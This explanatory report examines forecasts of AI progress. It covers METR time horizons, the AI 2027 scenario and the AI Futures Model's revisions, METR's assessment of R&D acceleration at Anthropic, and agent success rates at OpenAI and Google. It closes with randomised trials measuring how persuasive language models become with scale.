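Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far their tasks were from real work. They scored each of the longer tasks by counting how many of 16 features of real work it had, such as being new to the person doing it, drawing on a limited resource or needing coordination in real time. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered success by about 8%, after allowing for task length.

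Success rates on tasks of under an hour had risen by 40 percentage points since the start of 2023 for both the messier and the cleaner tasks. This gives some support to the expectation that the trend will carry over to open-ended work. But even the messier tasks were tidy compared with writing a research paper, and more so compared with running a business.

Real work also depends on knowing a project's people and history, but METR designed its tasks so that a newcomer could do them from the instructions alone. When METR timed contractors on problems in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 40-hour task by METR's measure would take someone who already knew the project about two to eight hours.

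## Scenario models of automated AI research

Extrapolating from past trends could underestimate future progress if AI began to do much of the research that produces the next AI. A few forecasters have built explicit models of this feedback. They use a measured trend to estimate when AI will reach a milestone such as automating programming, then calculate how much faster research would go after that. If these models are right, the forecast dates for other abilities should be earlier too.

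### The scenario of April 2025

The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, that fully automates its programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence, AI far better than any person, by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was predictive accuracy. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. The published version has two endings, one in which the race between companies continues and one in which it slows down.

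Many readers took the year in the title as the date the group expected. The group later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its median dates were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later decades. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the total chance reaches 50%.

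### How the model turns a trend into a date

In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published the AI Futures Model, which produces dates and probabilities instead of a single scenario. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model uses a measured trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. For instance, a forecaster might decide that an Automated Coder needs an 80% time horizon of one working year, then use past models to estimate how much effective compute that would take. The model also projects effective compute forward. As AI takes over more of the research, algorithms improve faster, so effective compute grows faster and produces AI that can take over still more. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher,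 a later milestone, would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Another later milestone, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The original model relied on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives, the revenue of AI companies and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They also published a simple version of the uplift method. If *U* is today's uplift, *U*\* is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and *U* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

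*d* × log₂((*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. With these values, reaching an Automated Coder takes 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months from August 2026. The table changes one value at a time, using other figures the three forecasters discussed.

| Values used | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
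|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central values | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

### Which inputs are measurements

The evidence on today's uplift conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4. Kokotajlo uses a value of 2, which he chose by judgment.

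Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, thought it very unlikely that AI was helping as much as the survey figure suggested. Taken literally, he wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the figure implies that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

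Kokotajlo also used judgment for the doubling time. Anthropic's surveys implied about 2 months, or 3.5 months when corrected for one unusually strong model. He used 5 months, partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower. The time-horizon method depends even more on judgment. METR measures models' time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon a model would need to be an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

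The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the uncertain inputs for each method.

### How the scenario's predictions turned out

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but gained only about a fifth of that. The predictions about OpenAI's finances were closer. Its annualized revenue, the clearest success, reached about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion, and its valuation reached the predicted $500 billion in October instead of June.

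The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group first averaged within each category, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Grading the time-horizon forecast is harder because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the curve on that graph, but 104% as fast as a central curve from the group's 2025 model. The published curve is the fairer test because readers could see it in advance.

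The scenario was close in predicting that coding agents would be useful but unreliable, and that AI assistants for everyday computer tasks would struggle to find users. But it put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the group estimated the real lead among American companies at zero to two months.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written in autumn 2025, was more favorable. It found that reality was about a month behind the scenario and that essentially everything predicted for August had happened by the end of September, though it noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. A month is also a long delay for a scenario that was only five months old at the end of August, because taking six months instead of five means progress at 83% of the predicted pace. The review was also too favorable about SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was still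 below 85% at the end of the year.

*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions and found that its risks were tending to arrive before its capabilities. Forecasters at FutureSearch had studied the original timelines model and expected superhuman coders to take longer than it projected. A year later, they wrote that many of the scenario's specifics looked "scarily close" to reality.

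At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would run from about December 2027 to the middle of 2029. By August 2026, the group had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. AI progress will almost certainly miss one of the scenario's markers for the end of 2026. A central trajectory at the scenario's speed had the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks by then, but METR's results in November put even the 50% horizon of the best models at about one week.

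### Two years of revisions

During 2025 the group moved its forecast dates later, and during 2026 it moved them earlier. The table gives two members' median dates for an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mostly to new data. METR had released a new set of tasks, and new models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

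A simple calculation shows how much each change could matter. With plain exponential growth from the 80% horizon of 1.5 hours that METR had measured by that spring, reaching three working years would take 66 months at the old doubling time and 48 at the new one. Lowering the target to one working year as well would reduce this to about 42 months. Roughly three-quarters of the reduction therefore comes from the shorter doubling time, which is based on a new reading of the data, and a quarter from the lower target, which is based on an impression of one model. The AI Futures Model gives earlier dates because it allows growth to speed up.

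In August the three forecasters said their timelines had become slightly shorter. They remained very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval for an Automated Coder, for example, ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Their most important new evidence was an investigation by METR.

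### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

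Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reported that METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gain. METR's other possible explanation was that Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

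METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

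Readers also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The 80% is therefore an informed guess by people who saw more than anyone else outside the company.

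The result also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the company's fastest earlier sustained rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

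### From METR's estimate to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The arithmetic is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, where 0.9 is the extra speed and 0.8 is AI's share of it. At the ends of METR's range, the same formula gives 1.24 and 2.6.

A speed-up of 1.7 put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's, had implied a less than 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

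The group's new forecast draws on several methods. In one, it kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May, the dates moved later. Simpler extrapolations, such as extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

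The filtered result deserves the least trust. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of simulated futures would pass the filter. If so few pass because he chose slightly wrong values for some inputs, those that do may still be a good guide to 2027, but if the model's structure is wrong, there is little reason to trust its predictions of what comes next. The group looked for the cause of the error but could not reach a firm conclusion.

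### Whether researchers can really be that much faster

Cotra explained why doubling the pace of overall AI progress would take much more than twice the research labour. If training compute and better algorithms contribute equally to growth in effective compute, and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to double. Algorithmic progress depends in turn on labour and on computing power for experiments. If these two matter equally and the computing power stays on trend, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.

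Allowing for uncertainty, she estimated that doubling the pace would take 4 to 9 times the labour at first. By now it would take perhaps 10 times as much, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast.

Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that he largely accepted METR's findings at first but then changed his mind. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration it measured, but not computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Doubling it relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.24, roughly a quarter of the acceleration METR measured.

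Tadepalli also found the polls implausible. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculated that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. That figure understates the total speedup from AI, since GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding model and the question covers only what later models added. OpenAI's survey is still better evidence than a poll answered with emoji, because respondents had to consider what they would give up.

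### Responsive forecasters or a weak model

A good forecaster revises a forecast when important evidence arrives, so frequent revision is not in itself a fault. But the forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. In 2025 this group moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. It also published its reasons, its ranges and the probability that later proved embarrassing, so its record is much easier to judge than those of most company leaders.

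The size of the November change is harder to defend. Moving from a 4% chance to 50% requires evidence 24 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. METR's public evidence, with a range from 1.3 to 3 and a guess about AI's share, is probably not that strong. The group must therefore have decided that its August model was badly overconfident. That is a reasonable conclusion, but it also makes the revised model's probabilities less credible.

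One wrong input can ruin an elaborate model's forecast, as happened with a well-known model that Cotra built years earlier. According to a review by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's grading, the model predicted spending and the price of computing power well. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, based mainly on a study of one image-recognition task. He put the true rate at about 200%. A tenfold gain takes almost nine years at 30% a year, but only about two at 200%.

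The AI Futures Model's estimates of uplift have the same weakness, as the table of waiting times shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the November update but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

### From automated research to everything else

A model of AI research can forecast the research accurately but still be wrong about what follows. Tadepalli noted that METR's assessment contains no evidence about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to an AI that matches experts at nearly everything. Many people with later timelines expect that step to be slow, because AI would need data from fields where results are hard to collect. In persuasion, for example, a faster researcher would still have to wait to learn how people voted.

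Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback will be so strong even within research. In a podcast discussion with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said that their main disagreement was about a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and each improvement speeds up the next until ten years of progress fit into perhaps six months. Erdil put the chance of this in the next three years at 10% to 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and expected current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data, to disappear quickly once AI had automated research.

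Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gave about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He and Kokotajlo both thought that chance high enough to need a serious plan. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

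## Long tasks in real work, compared with the forecasts

By November 2026, the best AI models could complete about half of the technical test tasks that take a person a working week. That autumn, OpenAI and Google published data on the tasks their own researchers give to AI agents. On this real work, agents were reliable only for much shorter tasks than the trend in METR's time horizons suggests. But in the same year, engineers used agents to rewrite very large programs in days or months.

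### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task

On November 18, OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

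Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models (run them for users). An agent monitoring a run can look for known signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in the loss. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, and some of its faults appear only under heavy use. These differences probably explain much of the gap, though the monitoring tasks may also have been shorter.

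These success rates are rougher than METR's. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify tasks as successes or failures, and sorted them by how long a person would probably have taken, without timing anyone. METR timed people on most of its tasks. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can skew the rate. For example, if the classifier could judge 100 tasks, of which 46 succeeded, but could not judge another 50, of which 10 succeeded, the reported rate would be 46%. The rate for all 150 would be about 37%. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so they are not directly comparable with September's.

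The tasks researchers choose to delegate change over time. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, increasing monitoring from 20% to 60% of a mix of the two would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 57%, even if the agents did not improve. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. But researchers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

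Counting only unaided successes also understates how useful the agents are. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting an agent may save most of a day, but the November success rates leave out such tasks.

Other evidence suggests that agents do a lot of useful work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. By October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day for every researcher, though running time is a poor measure of the quality of the results.

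OpenAI's data contain less evidence of planning. Very little of the text its agents produced in September was high-level planning. Plans are short compared with code, so this is only weak evidence that researchers do the planning themselves. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

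### Google's data

Google included comparable data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which it updated on October 13, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compared these data with OpenAI's. His figures imply that Google's agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes, compared with about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents.

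Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. This can be consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, because scores on well-specified tasks can rise faster without the whole research process speeding up.

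### Naam's comparison with the trend lines

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) had already been sceptical that AI will rapidly improve itself. On November 21, Naam argued that the companies' data contradict the most influential charts of AI progress. One of these is METR's, which the AI Futures Project called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

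Naam first argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems over the messy ones that make up much of real work, because a computer has to be able to mark each task as a success or failure. Naam credits METR with trying to close this gap. METR has begun testing judgment, and current models do badly on those tests.

The companies' agents finish nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, but the estimated task length at which they succeed 80% of the time is only 12 minutes. METR's formula gives a similar result. Placing OpenAI's two October success rates at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two task-length ranges, gives a curve with a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

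That 16 minutes is a rough estimate, because it comes from extending the curve well below the shortest task in either range. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. If they had completed 37%, it would be under 10 minutes.

Naam then needs the horizon that METR's trend implies for the same models. METR's older tasks had become too easy to measure the newest models reliably, so he estimates those models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This kind of conversion uses models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon to estimate how much the horizon grows with each ECI point, then applies that relation to models that have only an ECI score.

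Comparing growth rates gives a rough conversion from ECI scores to time horizons. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, and horizons have grown about tenfold a year according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. So 14 points correspond to a tenfold longer horizon, and one point to a horizon about 18% longer. GPT-5 scores 150 and had a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours on METR's January tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at its release, so its 50% horizon would be about 50 hours. If its 80% horizon is a quarter as long, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was, it would be about 12 hours.

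Naam made three comparisons. The approximate hours in the first two rows are his ratios multiplied by 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

| Source of the expected horizon | Expected 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's horizon | Ratio to Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion for the companies' own models | 6–7 hours | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 17–22 hours | 111 | 114 |
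| ECI conversion for the best model on September 1 | 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |

The first row is the fairest test of METR's measure, because it compares the same models on benchmarks and in real work. The second row also depends on the scenario's forecast of how quickly AI would improve. In the third row, Naam compares the best model from any company with the agents that OpenAI and Google were using.

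Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. By METR's formula, OpenAI's figures also give a slow rise in the 80% horizon between March and October, from 13 minutes to 16. But the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours over the same period, doubling about every five months. Agents improved more on the longer tasks, so the fitted curve became flatter and the 80% horizon hardly moved.

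A five-month doubling time is slower than the 3.6 months on METR's newest tasks but faster than METR's long-run trend of about seven months. Naam's conclusion about slow growth therefore depends on choosing the 80% horizon. An employer who wants to leave agents unsupervised has good reason to use the 80% horizon, and would want an even higher success rate for work where mistakes are expensive. For work that someone will check anyway, the 50% horizon is more useful.

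### How much of the gap survives the objections

One of the three objections Naam discusses is that the ECI may not be the best measure. In the rough conversion above, an error of five points changes the horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR's November results provide a check. If the best models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, their 80% horizon is probably nearer 10 hours than 26.7, and using 10 hours would make the ratio to OpenAI's horizon 50 instead of 133.

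The objection is weaker against the other comparisons. The 6–7 hours that Naam's ratios imply for the companies' own models is compatible with METR's results, and the *AI 2027* comparison does not use the ECI. A better conversion would shrink the largest ratios but still leave a big difference.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam says he uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls it irresponsible that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report, and he wants AI companies to compete on openness.

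According to figures published by Anthropic and reported by The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It cannot be converted into a time horizon because it does not measure how often Claude succeeded at tasks of a given length.

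A lead for Anthropic could not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with their own expected horizons. It could explain only part of the larger ratios for the best model. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a factor of 33 equals a lead of about 18 months. The AI Futures Project estimated the lead among American companies at no more than two months, which would account for a factor of about 1.5.

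The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher may ask an agent to make a program twice as fast when that can't be done, or to fix an experiment that rests on a bad idea. METR, by contrast, mostly uses tasks that at least one person has completed. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, agents would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

Leaving out those impossible tasks would double the 80% horizon in the rough calculation, from 16 minutes to about 33. If 30% of tasks were impossible, the horizon for the rest would be about 77 minutes. The real share is unknown and probably differs between short and long tasks. Success rates on very short tasks would help estimate it, because a rate that stayed at 85% however short the tasks were would suggest that something other than length caused the failures. Comparing agents with researchers on the same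 requests would be even better, since people would also fail at the impossible ones.

The biggest difference may be whose working time the companies and METR use. METR designed its tasks for people new to a project. OpenAI's tasks come from researchers who already know their projects, so a "three-hour" task may mean three hours for one of them. METR found that newcomers to its own code took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. If the same ratio holds at OpenAI, a task that takes one of its researchers three hours would take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours.

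Dividing the ratios of 33 and 41 by 5 to correct for familiarity and by 2 to correct for impossible tasks leaves a gap of about three to four times. Larger corrections are possible and could close the gap entirely. However, METR's evidence on familiarity comes from one small set of problems, and OpenAI's estimates may not refer to its own staff. Naam's data are therefore weak evidence that METR greatly overstates what models can do on METR's own kind of task, but good evidence that a manager should not assume an agent with a 10-hour horizon can be left alone with a 10-hour job.

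### The large software rewrites of 2026

Two software projects from 2026 seem to contradict these short horizons. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the rewrite took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, as Engineer's Codex reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). One engineer, who drove most of the work with a team in support, said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

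If a forecaster had asked in January whether AI agents would do a year of a software team's work by the end of 2026, the GitHub project would be a good reason to answer yes. Neither project would count if the question required agents to work unaided, because each had an engineer in charge. OpenAI's November figures, by contrast, count only tasks that agents completed without intervention. Two successful rewrites also don't show how often such projects succeed, since companies have less reason to publicise the ones they abandon.

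Neither project implies a time horizon of a year, because METR tries to count only work that people cannot easily divide. Engineers can rewrite many of a large program's files and functions separately. They still have to make the pieces work together, but the original design already shows how they fit.

### How specifications and tests reconcile the two findings

A rewrite starts with an unusually precise specification, which is the behavior of the old program. An engineer can give both programs the same input and compare the results. If they differ, an agent can start looking for the mistake immediately, without needing a person to decide the right answer.

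Tests also make an unreliable agent much more useful. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing each piece of a project on each try, and tests catch every failure. If attempts were independent, it would complete 84% of the pieces within three tries and 95% within five. In practice, attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the agent would fail at some pieces every time. An engineer can then focus on those pieces.

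Without good tests, someone has to inspect every piece, even the correct ones. An unnoticed mistake can also spoil later work. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others that day.

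Much of the work in an AI laboratory has no equivalent of the old program. A researcher who asks an agent to find out why a new training method performs poorly may not know what a correct answer would look like. The agent could produce a plausible explanation, pass every available test and still be wrong. OpenAI's 25% success rate for serving code also suggests that even coding tasks can be hard to specify and check.

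Planning a wedding has the same problem to a greater degree, because the couple may not know what they want until they see the options. This may be one reason AI was still far from doing it in August.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects this division to last. He thinks people will be able to hand any task to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it. They will keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. In a software rewrite, that work could include deciding whether to do the rewrite, which old faults to preserve and when the new version is safe to release. If he is right, even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden break, because people would still limit the pace of change.

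Narayanan's main evidence comes from software engineering. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but he thinks it is still unclear whether users are better off. He also acknowledges that agents may soon overcome their current weaknesses in creativity and judgment.

If agents learned to turn a vague aim into a good specification, they could take over some of the work he expects people to keep. Success rates on well-specified tasks would not show that change, so a better test would give agents only the vague aim and measure how often they produced a usable result and how much help they needed.

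## Persuasion experiments on what larger models and further training add

Persuasiveness can't be tested automatically the way code can, so forecasters have no long record of benchmark results for it. The best evidence comes from a few large randomised trials, most of them led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In these trials, models trained with more compute were somewhat more persuasive, but changes to post-training or instructions often made a bigger difference.

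### How a persuasion trial works

In a typical trial, participants rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each person to a treatment or control group. The treatment group talks to a model instructed to argue for one side, while the control group has no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If the treatment group averages 58 and the control group 49, the effect is 9 percentage points.

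The control group is necessary because ratings can drift when people answer the same question twice. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in traits such as age, politics and stubbornness. Researchers usually also adjust for each person's first rating. This removes much of the noise, because someone who starts at 80 will probably end near 80.

An effect of 9 points is an average: everybody could have moved by 9 points, or a tenth of them by 90 and the rest not at all. It does not mean that 9% of people switched sides. Some trials instead measure the share of people who support a policy, and their results are not on the same scale.

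Comparing how persuasive two models are requires many participants. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after the adjustment, a trial with 1,000 people per model has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way for the difference between the models. Narrowing it to half a point would take more than 12,000 people per model. A trial with a few hundred participants can show that AI persuades people, but rarely which model is more persuasive.

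A trial that randomly assigns people to models can establish that one particular model is more persuasive than another. But a trend across models of different sizes may not be due to size, because size is not randomly assigned, and larger models are often newer and have had different post-training.

### The 2024 trial and its forecast

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, used 24 models to write 720 messages on ten US political issues. In April and May 2024, they ran a trial with 25,982 American adults. Each person in the AI group read one message of about 150 to 250 words and did not converse with a model. The researchers gave all the open-weight base models the same short instruction training so that differences in post-training would not distort the comparison.

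A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in parameter count added about 2.9 points (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm), which the researchers described as sharply diminishing returns. They found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the much larger Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo.

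Size looks less important in that comparison than on the study's trend line. The researchers assumed that the two closed models had 300 billion parameters each, and on the trend line a model of that size scores 4.7 points higher than one with 7 billion. Qwen1.5-7B may have been unusually persuasive for its size, or the trial may have been too small to detect the gap.

Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages on whether they were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. The best models already had full marks, so the researchers expected an "imminent ceiling" on what further scaling could add to static messages. This forecast relied mainly on the adjusted analysis, which they had not registered in advance. They also warned that models trained specifically to persuade might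 do better.

### What ten times the compute added in conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues next studied conversations instead of messages. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two turns, but conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

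Conversing with a model changed people's opinions much more than reading a single message from it. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers estimated the persuasive effect of each of 17 models and fitted a line relating it to training compute. (They call this "effective compute", but they mean the number of operations, without an adjustment for better algorithms.) The largest model used about 64,000 times the compute of the smallest. A more flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line, so there was no clear sign that the effect levelled off within that range.

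The table shows the gain for each tenfold increase in compute. The last column is that gain plus 10.6 points, the researchers' baseline for frontier models in 2025. The brackets show 95% intervals.

| Models in the fit | Gain per tenfold increase | Effect predicted at ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 12.2 (11.7 to 12.7) |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) | 12.4 (12.0 to 12.9) |
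| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) | 10.9 (9.4 to 12.5) |

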